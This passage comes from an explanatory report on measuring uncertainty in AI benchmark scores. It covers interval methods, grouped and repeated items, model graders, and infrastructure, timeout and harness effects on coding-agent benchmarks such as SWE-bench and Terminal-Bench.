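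The Bayesian interval for 20 out of 20 excludes 100%, the score the model got, because the method always cuts off the top 2.5% of the probability. An evaluator who finds this odd can instead use the narrowest range containing 95% of the probability, which here runs from 86.7% to 100%.

All four intervals describe general skill, so they are usually too wide for predicting a re-run on the same 20 questions.

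### How often each interval contains the true value

Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage by simulation. They drew 100 true values at random between 0% and 100%, and for each one they simulated 200 datasets at each of four test sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for a total of 80,000. They calculated intervals for each dataset with every method and counted how many contained the true value. Five repetitions of the whole experiment gave nearly identical coverage.

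With 100 items, the usual formula's 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse on smaller tests. Much of the shortfall comes from scores of 0% or 100%, where the interval has zero width and misses the true value. If all true values are equally likely, then all scores from 0 to n correct answers are too, and two in every n + 1 datasets score 0% or 100%. With three items this happens half the time, so coverage can't exceed 50%. The maximum is 82% with 10 items, 94% with 30 and 98% with 100.

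The bootstrap was also inadequate. This method draws thousands of new datasets from the observed results, with replacement, and uses the spread of their averages as the error bar. If the model got all 20 questions right, every redrawn dataset also contains 20 right answers, so the interval again has no width.

Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time even on the smallest tests, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. But the Bayesian method had an advantage because the simulated true values came from the same uniform distribution it used as its prior, which guarantees the right average coverage. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with true values bunched around 50%, 83% or 17%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide on small tests, but the excess width shrank fairly quickly as the number of items grew.

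Averaging coverage over all true values can hide poor coverage for strong models. For a model with a true value of 95%, exact binomial arithmetic shows that the usual formula's interval contains that value only 64% of the time with 20 items, mainly because the model gets a perfect score 36% of the time. With 100 items, coverage is still only 88%. With 20 items, Wilson and uniform-prior intervals both cover this true value 92.5% of the time, and Clopper–Pearson intervals cover it 98.4% of the time. Of these methods, only Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage for every true value.

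Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested more methods for *evalstats*, a free program that chooses an interval to suit the data. He simulated models with 12 true pass rates from 2% to 98%, generating 2,000 datasets for each combination of pass rate and test size. He also took small random subsets of real benchmark results and treated the full benchmark's average as the true value. The table shows coverage for right-or-wrong items.

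| Items | Usual formula, simulated | Usual formula, real | Wilson, simulated | Wilson, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 84.9% | 95.6% | 96.1% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 90.7% | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 92.9% | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| 80 | 90.1% | 94.0% | 96.0% | 96.1% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 94.9% | 94.6% | 96.2% |

Seven of the 12 simulated pass rates were within 10 points of 0% or 100%, where the usual formula is weakest. This probably explains why the formula did slightly worse here at 100 items than in the experiment by Bowyer and colleagues. On real results, its coverage shortfall had disappeared by 100 items. But the Wilson interval's coverage on the same data was above 95%, so the real-data test may have been slightly too easy for every method.

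The bootstrap did about as badly as the usual formula on simulated data, with coverage rising from 69.4% at 15 items to 91.4% at 100. Clopper–Pearson's coverage averaged 97.6% and never fell below 95%, but its intervals were about 10% wider than Wilson's. A Bayesian method for single scores averaged 94.9%, but its worst-case coverage was 81%, compared with 90.8% for Wilson. A uniform prior gives about 81% with 10 items and a true value of 98%. The prior pulls the interval towards 50%, so a model that gets 9 out of 10 has an upper limit of 97.7%, just below the true value. The interval contains the true value only if the model gets all 10 right, which happens 82% of the time.

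### Questions that come in groups

None of these intervals is valid if the items are related. Suppose a 20-question test has four passages with five questions each, and a model answers every question correctly on two passages and none on the other two. The usual standard error for 10 out of 20 is 11.2 points, but the model has succeeded on two of the four passages, and the standard error for two out of four independent items is 25 points.

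Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences that adjusts for such groups:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄))

s_i and s_j are the scores on two questions from the same group, s̄ is the average score on the test, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions within a group. In the example, each pair contributes 0.25, because both scores are 0.5 above the average or both are 0.5 below it. Each of the four groups has 20 ordered pairs, so the sum is 80 × 0.25 = 20. Dividing by 20² gives 0.05, and adding the original SE² of 0.0125 gives 0.0625, whose square root is 0.25, or 25 points. If the questions in a group were unrelated, the products would tend to cancel and leave the original standard error.

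The adjustment can be large. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it raised the standard error for one of Anthropic's models from 0.44 points to 1.34, so the questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 school math problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51.

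With few groups, clustered standard errors can fail for the same reasons as the usual formula. They estimate the variation between groups from the observed scores, so a model that answers everything correctly still gets a standard error of zero. Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions and found that clustered intervals covered the true value too rarely on small tests. Only a Bayesian method that modeled the groups reached 95% coverage at every test size.

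That method has two unknowns, the overall accuracy θ and a number d that controls how similar the groups are. The correlation between two questions in a group is 1/(1 + d), so d = 1 gives a correlation of 0.5. The computer draws 10,000 pairs of θ and d from their priors, weights each pair by how well it predicts the observed number of correct answers in each group, and takes the middle 95% of the weighted values of θ. The method did well when θ came from a distribution other than its prior, and when θ was fixed at 50%, 80% or 95%. In the fixed-value tests, d still came from its prior, so those tests don't show what happens when an evaluator misjudges the grouping.

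### Several answers to the same question

An evaluator who can't afford more items can ask the model to answer each one several times. In Miller's example with evenly spread difficulties (a variance of 1/12 from item selection and 1/6 from chance), K answers per item multiply the total variance by

(1/12 + 1/(6K)) / (1/12 + 1/6) = (1 + 2/K)/3

Two answers per item cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and six by five ninths. On a 20-item test, four answers per item reduce the standard error from 11.2 points to 7.9. The same 80 answers spread over 80 different items would reduce it to 5.6.

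Repeated answers don't count as new items. Suppose a model answers each of 20 items ten times and gets 100 of the 200 answers right. Putting n = 200 into the usual formula gives a standard error of 3.5 points, but in the evenly spread example the correct figure is √((1/12 + 1/60)/20), or 7.1 points. The pooled interval is half as wide as it should be and would contain the true value only about 67% of the time. More answers per item would shrink the pooled error bar towards zero, but the true standard error would never fall below 6.5 points.

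Pooling overstates the standard error even for a re-run on the same 20 items. The only source of noise in that case is the randomness in the model's answers, so the standard error is √((1/6)/200), or 2.9 points, rather than the pooled 3.5.

Miller's remedy is to average the answers to each item, then calculate the standard error from the 20 averages. Because the averages can fall between 0 and 1, Wilson's formula no longer applies directly. For such scores, Arawjo recommends a t-interval on a logit scale. A t-interval replaces 1.96 with a larger number on small tests (2.09 for 20 items) to allow for uncertainty in the standard error. The limits are calculated as log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and converting them back to percentages keeps them between 0% and 100%. On simulated fractional scores with 15 items, this method had 95.4% coverage and the bootstrap had 86.2%. *Evalstats* also includes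 a version of Wilson's interval for repeated answers, but Arawjo leaves its validation to later work.

### Miller against Bowyer and colleagues

Miller recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem as the general method. If the test has many questions, they work for any score with finite variance, including scores that give partial credit. They also extend to groups of questions and repeated answers. Miller points out that using p(1 − p) for partial credit, as Meta did in its report on Llama 3, makes error bars too wide. For example, if a model got half marks on every question, p(1 − p) would be at its maximum even though the scores didn't vary at all.

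Bowyer and colleagues object that nobody can easily tell in advance how many items are enough, though they don't dispute that this usually works when its assumptions hold. They deliberately give no threshold and argue that evaluators should default to methods that also work on small tests, since these are equally easy to use and do no worse on large ones.

HumanEval, a programming test that Miller uses as an illustration, has 164 problems, which puts it in the disputed range. If a model solves 137 of them, the usual formula gives an interval of 77.9% to 89.2% and Wilson gives 77.1% to 88.4%, a difference that few readers would care about. If it solves 161, the usual formula gives 96.1% to 100.2%, which has an impossible upper limit, and Wilson gives 94.8% to 99.4%. Wilson works in both cases, so Bowyer and colleagues have the better argument for right-or-wrong items without groups.

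Their case is less clear for grouped questions. They know of no ready-made non-Bayesian method for small grouped tests, and their own method requires an assumption about how similar the groups are. Clustered standard errors need no such assumption and should work well with hundreds of groups. Accounting for the grouping can also matter far more than the choice of interval, as it does on DROP. On a right-or-wrong test with thousands of independent items, the usual formula and Wilson's give almost the same interval unless the score is very close to 0% or 100%.

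Part of the apparent disagreement over partial credit comes from two uses of the term F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Miller means an F1 calculated for each answer and then averaged over the test, which the central limit theorem covers. Bowyer and colleagues mean an F1 calculated once from the totals for the whole test, which is not an average, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

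Neither side favours the bootstrap. Miller thinks it is unnecessary for ordinary averages, and Bowyer and colleagues show that it fails on small tests. Arawjo advises against using it on tests with fewer than 100 items.

### Models with several levels

Tests of AI agents often have several levels of grouping, for instance ten attempts at each task and five tasks on each topic. A hierarchical model estimates the variation at every level together. A simple version is

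log-odds of success on task i = a + b_i

where a is the model's general ability and b_i measures how easy task i is. The b_i come from a bell curve centred on zero, whose width the data determine. Evaluators can add further terms for the topic, the harness or the amount of reasoning allowed.

Estimating the tasks together moves extreme results towards the average. In the grouped model that Bowyer and colleagues use, if overall accuracy θ is 60% and d is 5, a task with five successes in five attempts has an estimated success rate of (5 + 5 × 0.6)/(5 + 5), or 80%, instead of 100%. The estimate moves less for tasks with more attempts. Bowyer and colleagues say that an interval for a model's pass@k over a whole test would also need a hierarchical model, because the chance of success on one attempt differs between questions.

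The UK AI Security Institute has released software for this. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way to analyse tests with nested structure when running the most advanced systems is expensive. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compares the package's models with simpler methods. Methods that ignored the grouping gave biased estimates that could make AI models look significantly different when they weren't. A bootstrap that resampled whole groups accounted for the structure, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. On the agent test, the hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. A strong prior can also make an estimate stable but wrong, but the hierarchical models were also less biased on question-and-answer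 tests.

The NIST report that separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy uses generalized linear mixed models, which belong to the same family. They produce an interval, estimate each item's difficulty, and divide the variance between its sources. The difficulty estimates can help an evaluator find faulty items, such as a question that weak AI models answer correctly and strong ones get wrong. According to Arawjo, the NIST researchers restrict their analysis to right-or-wrong items and caution that very small benchmarks limit the usefulness of any frequentist method (one that uses no prior, such as Wilson's). He also considers mixed models hard to fit to small samples. With only four tasks, the data provide little information about how much tasks vary, so the result depends heavily on the evaluator's assumptions.

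Even a statistical model that accounts for question difficulty can understate the noise if the attempts aren't independent. Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than binomial sampling predicts, especially for agents. A slow server, for example, could make many attempts in the same run fail. Adding one parameter for the extra variation made their model fit the results markedly better on both AIME 2025 and Toolathlon, a test of agents that use tools.

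### When another model grades the answers

An interval reflects only the noise in the recorded scores. If a language model grades the answers too generously, adding items narrows the interval around the wrong value. When a re-run uses a different grader, the original grader's error appears as a difference in setup.

*Evalstats* corrects for this with prediction-powered inference, which combines many machine grades with a smaller number of human ones. In its simplest form,

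corrected score = average machine grade on all items + average of (human grade − machine grade) on the items that people checked

Suppose a model grader passes 70% of 200 answers, and people check a random sample of 50. The grader passed 34 of those 50 (68%) and the people passed 29 (58%). The grader's pass rate was 10 points too high, so the corrected score is 60%. The confidence interval for the corrected score has to include the uncertainty in both the original score and the correction. The sample must also be random, because a sample of unusually hard or easy cases would give the wrong correction.

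Arawjo found that close agreement with people is not enough to justify using a model grader, although researchers often rely on it. For answers rated from 1 to 5, uncorrected grades produced the most false differences between systems when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on common measures, a level that researchers call almost perfect. The risk of a false difference returned to normal only above 0.99. With right-or-wrong grades, closer agreement reduced the risk but didn't remove it.

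The machine grades still add information after the correction. If ρ is the correlation between human and machine grades and people check m of N items, using the machine grades multiplies the effective number of human grades by about 1/(1 − ρ²(1 − m/N)). With ρ² = 0.4 and 50 of 200 items checked, this factor is 1.43, so the 50 human grades give the same precision as about 71 would alone. Arawjo suggests using a model grader when ρ² is at least 0.4 and rejecting it below 0.2.

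### Choosing an interval

For a single score and a claim about general skill, the choice depends mainly on how the evaluator collected the data.

| Data | Suitable 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Independent right-or-wrong items, one answer each | Wilson |
| The same, when coverage must never fall below 95% | Clopper–Pearson |
| Partial credit, or several answers to each item | t-interval on the logit scale, using one average per item |
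| Items in hundreds of groups | Usual formula with clustered standard errors |
| Items in a few groups, or several levels of grouping | Hierarchical Bayesian model, with the priors stated |
| Answers graded by a model, with people checking a random sample | Prediction-powered interval |

Clopper–Pearson's extra width may be worth accepting when a test measures a dangerous capability, because an upper limit that is too low could lead a developer to leave out safeguards. If a developer publishes the number of correct answers and the number of items, a reader can calculate either of the first two intervals without access to the model.

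Opinions differ about the smallest tests. *Evalstats* reports no statistics below 15 items, a cutoff that Arawjo describes as only loosely based on his simulations. Bowyer and colleagues calculate Bayesian intervals for as few as three items. An interval from so few items can be valid but too wide to be of much use. For three correct answers out of three, the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 29% to 100%.

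## Coding agents re-run many times and on different machines

A coding agent is a language model that a harness runs in a loop. The model writes a command, the harness executes it on a computer, and the model reads the output before writing the next command. In a question-and-answer test, a chance difference can change only the rest of the answer, but in an agent test it can also change what the model reads next, because a different command returns different output. The computer can also make a run fail, for example if a program runs out of memory, a download stalls, or the time limit expires.

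*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compares two attempts by the same model at a task from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The agent had to add a method to a class called Paginator. Both attempts ran at temperature zero, where rounding can still change a token, and they were identical for the first 93 tokens. The first attempt then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second with "Let me check the Django source code". The first searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. The second searched a whole directory, examined the code more carefully and solved the task.

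The attempts also differed at many later steps, so the example doesn't prove that the wording at token 94 decided the outcome. To test this, researchers would need to restart many attempts from each version of the sentence and compare the success rates.

### Ten runs of the same 500 tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues ran three open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems reported by users of open-source software. Automated tests check whether the agent has fixed each problem. Each model ran in two harnesses, nano-agent and R2E-Gym, both at temperature zero and at its recommended temperature. Ten runs of each of the 12 configurations produced 60,000 attempts, averaging 31 tool calls each. The table gives the average score and the standard deviation between runs, in percentage points.

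| Model and harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, about what these standard deviations predict, since ten random results typically span three standard deviations. The abstract reports standard deviations "exceeding 1.5 percentage points even at temperature 0", which is true of three of the six temperature-zero configurations. The measured standard deviation was not lower at temperature zero for any model and harness, and it was higher for four of the six. But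 a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter, and even the six comparisons together don't establish an increase.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped treating SWE-bench Verified as a measure of coding ability, after an audit found faulty grading tests and signs that models had seen some of the problems in training. These faults matter less when researchers compare a model only with itself on the same tasks, so they can still use the benchmark to measure noise. But the faults may make the noise look smaller, because an agent fails a task with an impossible test every time and probably solves a memorized one every time.

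The total scores varied only slightly more than the BF16 scores of Yuan and colleagues' models on the 500 problems of MATH500, where the standard deviations were 0.8 to 1.6 points. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify the variation, but if the outcomes of 500 tasks are independent, the standard deviation of the score can't exceed √(0.25/500), or 2.2 points, however many steps each task takes. Only something that affects many tasks at once, such as a slow server, could raise it above that.

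To find out how many runs an evaluator needs, Bjarnason and colleagues use the formula

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ)²

Here n is the number of runs per agent, σ is the standard deviation between runs, and Δ is the true difference to detect. The two constants give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With σ at 1.5 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes two runs per agent, a 2-point difference takes nine, and a 1-point difference takes 36. These run counts apply to differences on the same 500 tasks.

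The choice of harness affected scores much more than chance did. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% with nano-agent and 34.9% with R2E-Gym. One possible reason is that R2E-Gym allowed at most 100 tool calls while nano-agent allowed 500, but the harnesses also differed in other ways. Epoch AI accordingly reports results on Terminal-Bench, another test of agents, for combinations of a model and a harness.

### Tasks that an agent solves only sometimes

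An agent's total score can stay steady while the set of tasks it solves changes a lot between runs. DeepSWE-preview, run with R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature, had a pass@1 of 34.4% and a pass@5 of 52.9%. Its probability of solving a task on all five attempts (pass^5) was 15.5%. It therefore solved about 37% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but not every time.

If every task had been equally hard for the agent, with a 34.4% chance of success on each attempt, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 would have been 0.5%. If the agent had always solved the same tasks, both would have been 34.4%. The real figures lie between these extremes, so the variance comes partly from chance within tasks and partly from differences between tasks. The usual binomial formula includes both and gives a standard error of 2.1 points for one run. The observed standard deviation of 1.5 points reflects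 only chance within tasks, which makes up about half of the variance.

Task-level results can also reveal variation that total scores hide. *SWE-agent* (2024) reported six runs of a GPT-4 agent on the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite. The scores ranged from 17.3% to 18.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.49 points. The paper concluded that average performance varied little, although results on individual tasks changed considerably.

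The paper's pass@k figures imply more noise than that. If a task has a success probability of x, its pass@2 is 1 − (1 − x)², and subtracting its pass@1 leaves x(1 − x), which is the variance due to chance. The average pass@2 was 23.89% and the average pass@1 was 17.94%, so the average variance is 0.0595. With 300 tasks, the standard deviation of a single run's score should then be √(0.0595/300), or 1.4 points. If the attempts were independent, six totals would agree as closely as these did in only about one experiment in fifty, so the low variance was probably luck.

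### Memory limits and the score of one Claude model

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment that began when the company's engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks, and got results that didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the containers, the isolated environments in which the agents worked. Most of these errors were unrelated to the model's ability.

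Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of processing power and memory for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount and treated it as a hard limit, so a brief spike in memory use could kill a container. The official leaderboard used a provider that let containers exceed it temporarily. Anthropic then ran one Claude model with the same harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit.

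| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | about 2 points higher (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the setting had no effect. Up to three times the recommended resources, the score hardly moved, because most of the attempts that the extra resources saved from crashing would have failed anyway. Beyond that, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, so fewer crashes can't explain the whole gain. More memory also let the agent use methods that had been impossible before. In one task, fitting a statistical network, some models began by installing a large set of Python packages. Under a tight limit, the container ran out of memory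 during installation, but models that wrote the mathematics themselves could still succeed.

The 6-point gap comes from a difference in setup, so more runs under each setting would not close it. An individual crash can look like noise, because memory use may spike on one attempt but not the next. But crashes lower the average score, because they can turn a success into a failure and never a failure into a success.

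Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher hard limit for each task, far enough apart to prevent accidental crashes but close enough that scores at the two levels "fall within noise of each other". For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it suggests a limit of three times the recommended resources. The p-value of 0.40 for the rise of about 2 points is weak evidence that this limit doesn't affect scores. It implies a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the 95% interval for the effect runs from roughly −3 to +7 points. Fewer runs also make the criterion easier to meet, because they increase the noise.

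Anthropic repeated the check on 227 SWE-bench problems, with 10 samples each, and raised the available memory to as much as five times the baseline. The score rose at each step, but by only 1.54 points in total. If chance varied each outcome about as much as it did for Devstral-2 with nano-agent, the standard error of that difference would be √(2 × 0.06/2,270), or 0.7 points, and the effect would be barely distinguishable from noise. A smaller effect is plausible because SWE-bench tasks need less memory.

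### Testing the 3-point rule and the 1-to-2-point interval

Anthropic concludes that leaderboard differences below 3 points "deserve skepticism" until the evaluation setups are documented and matched. It also says that simple binomial confidence intervals span 1 to 2 points, before counting any effect of infrastructure. Both figures depend on the number of tasks and runs.

A single run that scores 70% on 89 tasks has a binomial standard error of √(0.21/89), or 4.9 points, and a 95% interval of about ±9.5 points. Five runs, treated as 445 independent attempts, have a standard error of 2.2 points and an interval of ±4.3. Narrowing the interval to ±2 points would take about 23 runs. The figure of 1 to 2 points is far too small for one run, and it fits a moderate number of runs only if it means plus or minus one standard error. Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts per task, but the standard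 error implied by its p-value would fit eight to ten attempts.

Even with that many runs, the figure describes only a re-run on the same tasks. The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version with the same number of tasks, uses five attempts per task and gives margins of ±1.1 to ±1.7 points. The top entry scored 83.8% ± 1.2. If that margin is one standard error, chance within tasks accounts for a variance of 445 × 0.012², or 0.064, out of a total of 0.136. The remaining 0.072 comes from differences between tasks. The standard error for the agent's general skill is then

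√((0.072 + 0.064/5)/89) = 3.1 points

This gives a 95% interval of about ±6 points.

A similar calculation can check the 3-point rule. The next table shows the smallest difference between two scores that exceeds the 95% range of run-to-run noise when both evaluators use the same tasks and setup. It assumes a standard deviation of 1.5 points per run for SWE-bench Verified and uses the ±1.2 margin for Terminal-Bench 2.1.

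| Test | One run each | Five runs each | Ten runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks | 4.2 points | 1.9 points | 1.3 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, 89 tasks | 7.4 points | 3.3 points | 2.4 points |

A 3-point threshold is about right for noise alone when comparing two Terminal-Bench entries with five runs each, but it leaves no allowance for different machines. It is too lenient for single runs, even when the setups match exactly. With ten runs each on SWE-bench Verified and matched setups, it is too strict, because a 2-point gap would be good evidence of a real difference. If nobody has documented the setups, more runs can't show whether a gap is real, since memory limits alone moved one model's score by 6 points.

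### Time limits and shared servers

Time limits also change what a test measures. In September 2025, OpenBlock Labs submitted what looked like the top score on the first version of Terminal-Bench. It had given its agent 30 minutes for every task, although most tasks had a 5-minute limit. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), the change lengthened the limit on 75 tasks and shortened it on 3. The maintainers removed the score until the company resubmitted with the correct limits, and its agent again took first place.

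Agents often ran out of time on Terminal-Bench 2.0 as well. In *Terminal Bench 2.0*, the GitHub user simonw (2026) analysed 10,947 public attempts, mostly five per task for each of 27 entries. Timeouts made up 93% of the recorded errors and occurred in 15% of all attempts. One agent never timed out, while another timed out in 40% of its attempts. On a task that involved compiling the game Doom for an unusual processor, 89% of attempts timed out and none succeeded.

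When a task has a time limit, the speed of the model's server can affect the score. Suppose an agent has 30 minutes, calls the model 60 times and spends 5 minutes running commands. If the server takes 20 seconds per call, the agent finishes in 25 minutes, but at 30 seconds per call it would need 35 minutes, so the attempt fails. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates fluctuated with the time of day, probably because heavy traffic slows the API, but they didn't measure the effect.

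A developer can avoid this problem by reserving hardware for its own evaluations. An outside evaluator who uses the public API shares servers with other customers and can't easily do the same. Anthropic suggests running a test at several times of day and on several days. That would average out busy and quiet periods, but not a lasting difference in speed between the public service and the developer's reserved machines. Such a difference tends to lower the outsider's score.

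### The redesign of Terminal-Bench

In May 2026, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench announced version 2.1, which fixed 28 of the 89 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Eight of these had too few resources for at least one valid solution to finish consistently, and nine relied on outside software or services that had changed since the test's release. The largest gain in score was 12.1 points, for Anthropic's Claude Code agent with the Opus 4.6 model. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, compared 19 agents on the two versions and found that their ranking was stable, with a rank correlation of 0.958. Faults in a test may therefore matter more when checking whether a score passes a fixed level than when comparing agents under the same conditions.

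Version 3.0 had 74 new tasks, and the harness told each agent how much time it had. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), written by one of the benchmark's reviewers, tests across the whole set showed that agents were failing some tasks because the budget was too small for the work. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team followed Anthropic's method of running the tasks with ample resources and then choosing processor and memory settings that didn't affect the results. The team also replaced the separate time limits with an eight-hour limit for every task. The most advanced models now rarely or never run out of time, though Sonnet 5 sometimes does. Most remaining errors occur because a model refuses a task or exceeds its limit on output length.

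The longer limit should help outside evaluators in particular. When an agent finishes well within eight hours, a slow API usually delays the result without changing the score. The longer limit doesn't protect against API failures or a service that runs the model with different settings.

The team also removed eight tasks and fixed others, which left 66. On Snorkel AI's copy of the leaderboards, Opus 5 scored 42.7% on version 3.0 and 53.9% on version 4.0, and Fable 5 rose from 34.1% to 44.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol gained much less, from 34.6% to 37.3%. Because the task set changed along with the limits, these figures can't isolate the effect of more time and memory. They do show that a developer's score on one version can't be meaningfully compared with an outsider's score on the other.

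The maintainers now number versions to prevent such comparisons. A change to the tasks or the agent's resources raises the first digit and requires new runs. A change to the grading alone raises the second digit, so evaluators can regrade the saved work. Version 4.1 changed only the grading; Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* describes it as the same 66 tasks with updated graders.

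Better limits remove one source of disagreement, but the smaller task set leaves more noise. Opus 5.5 leads Snorkel AI's copy at 64.8% ± 3.1, a score consistent with five attempts per task. If the attempts are independent, run-to-run noise can't produce a standard error above 2.6 points, so this margin is probably a 95% interval. Two entries with margins of that size would have to differ by about 4.4 points for the gap to exceed run-to-run noise. Halving the margin would take four times as many attempts and raise the cost of evaluating Opus 5.5 from $4,700 to nearly $19,000.

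## One model measured twice: testing whether two scores disagree

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has four published scores on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 57.9%, and the Terminal-Bench leaderboard gives 58.2%. Artificial Analysis, which runs benchmarks independently of the developers, got 59.1% when it ran the tasks for its Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports 56% for its other ranking, the Coding Agent Index.

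Astra also has two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. Chance can't explain this 37-point gap, though it can easily explain the Terminal-Bench differences.

### The order of checks

An evaluator comparing two scores should check, in order, that both came from the same model version, items, harness and budget, and grader. The test for noise comes last because it assumes that everything else matches. The earlier checks also take less work, since they mostly involve reading documentation. The scores published around Astra's launch show how each check can fail.

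Two scores listed under the same model name may come from different versions or combinations of models. OpenAI notes that the GPT-5.6 Sol in its API differs slightly from the one in ChatGPT's chat mode. Artificial Analysis lists Anthropic's Fable 5.1 "with fallback". OpenAI used a similar setup on a health test, where Opus 5 answered whenever Fable 5.1 refused, so that score reflects both models.

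OpenAI's launch table reports a score of 61.2 for Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, while Artificial Analysis reports 53. OpenAI's table used version 4.1.1 of the index, and Artificial Analysis's score comes from version 4.3, which has harder coding tasks and a different set of office tasks.

**Harness and budget.** These account for the ARC-AGI-3 gap, as the comparison below shows.

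**Grader.** On AutomationBench, a test of office work across several applications, OpenAI reports 41.4% for Astra and Artificial Analysis reports 68.5%. The 68.5% includes partial credit for each completed objective. Artificial Analysis also reports that Astra completed every objective without breaking a rule on 41.6% of the tasks, almost the same as OpenAI's figure.

Terminal-Bench's version numbers make some of these checks quick because they show whether a change requires new runs or only regrading. If only the third digit differs, the old results remain valid. Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has saved the files an agent produces and graded them in a separate container, which makes regrading possible. If two evaluators used different graders, they can apply one grader to both sets of files without new runs.

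### The Terminal-Bench scores

OpenAI doesn't say how many runs produced its 57.9%, but a single run of the 66 tasks couldn't have, because 38 successes would give 57.6% and 39 would give 59.1%. If every task counts equally, it takes at least five attempts per task to get 57.9%, with 191 successes in 330 attempts. The leaderboard's 58.2% fits 192 successes in 330.

For two independent measurements A and B, the standard error of the difference is

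SE_difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

The leaderboard gives Astra a margin of ±2.8 points for variation between runs. If this is a 95% interval, like the margin for Opus 5.5 on the same leaderboard, the standard error is 1.43 points. If OpenAI also made five attempts at each task, or 330 in total, the variance of a single attempt due to chance, averaged over the tasks, is 330 × 0.0143², or 0.067. Artificial Analysis made three attempts at each task, or 198 in total, so its standard error would be √(0.067/198), or 1.84 points. The standard error of the difference between the two scores would then be √(1.43² + 1.84²), or 2.3 points.

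The gap between 57.9% and 59.1% is half of that. Two sets of runs with no real difference between them would disagree by at least this much about 60% of the time. The 3-point gap between Artificial Analysis's own two scores is not unusual either, since it equals about 1.2 standard errors if both scores are averages of three runs. The Coding Agent Index ran Astra in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, so part of this gap could be a small harness effect, but noise alone could also explain it.

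### The ARC-AGI-3 scores

ARC Prize's Standard harness lets the model write notes and carry them from one turn to the next. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work. The two headline scores also came from runs at different reasoning effort levels, "max" for the 62.7% and "high" for the 99.9%. ARC Prize tested both harnesses at six effort levels, so readers can compare the harnesses at the same level.

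| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

ARC Prize's announcement gives neither the number of games behind these scores nor the number of repeats, but an upper limit on the noise is enough here. When every game's score lies between 0 and 1 and the average is p, the variance can't exceed p(1 − p). Even with only ten independent games and one run of each, the standard error of the difference at maximum effort would be at most 16 points, less than half the smallest gap in the table. All six gaps are also in the same direction. The table doesn't show whether Astra really does better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low effort, because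 that reversal could be noise.

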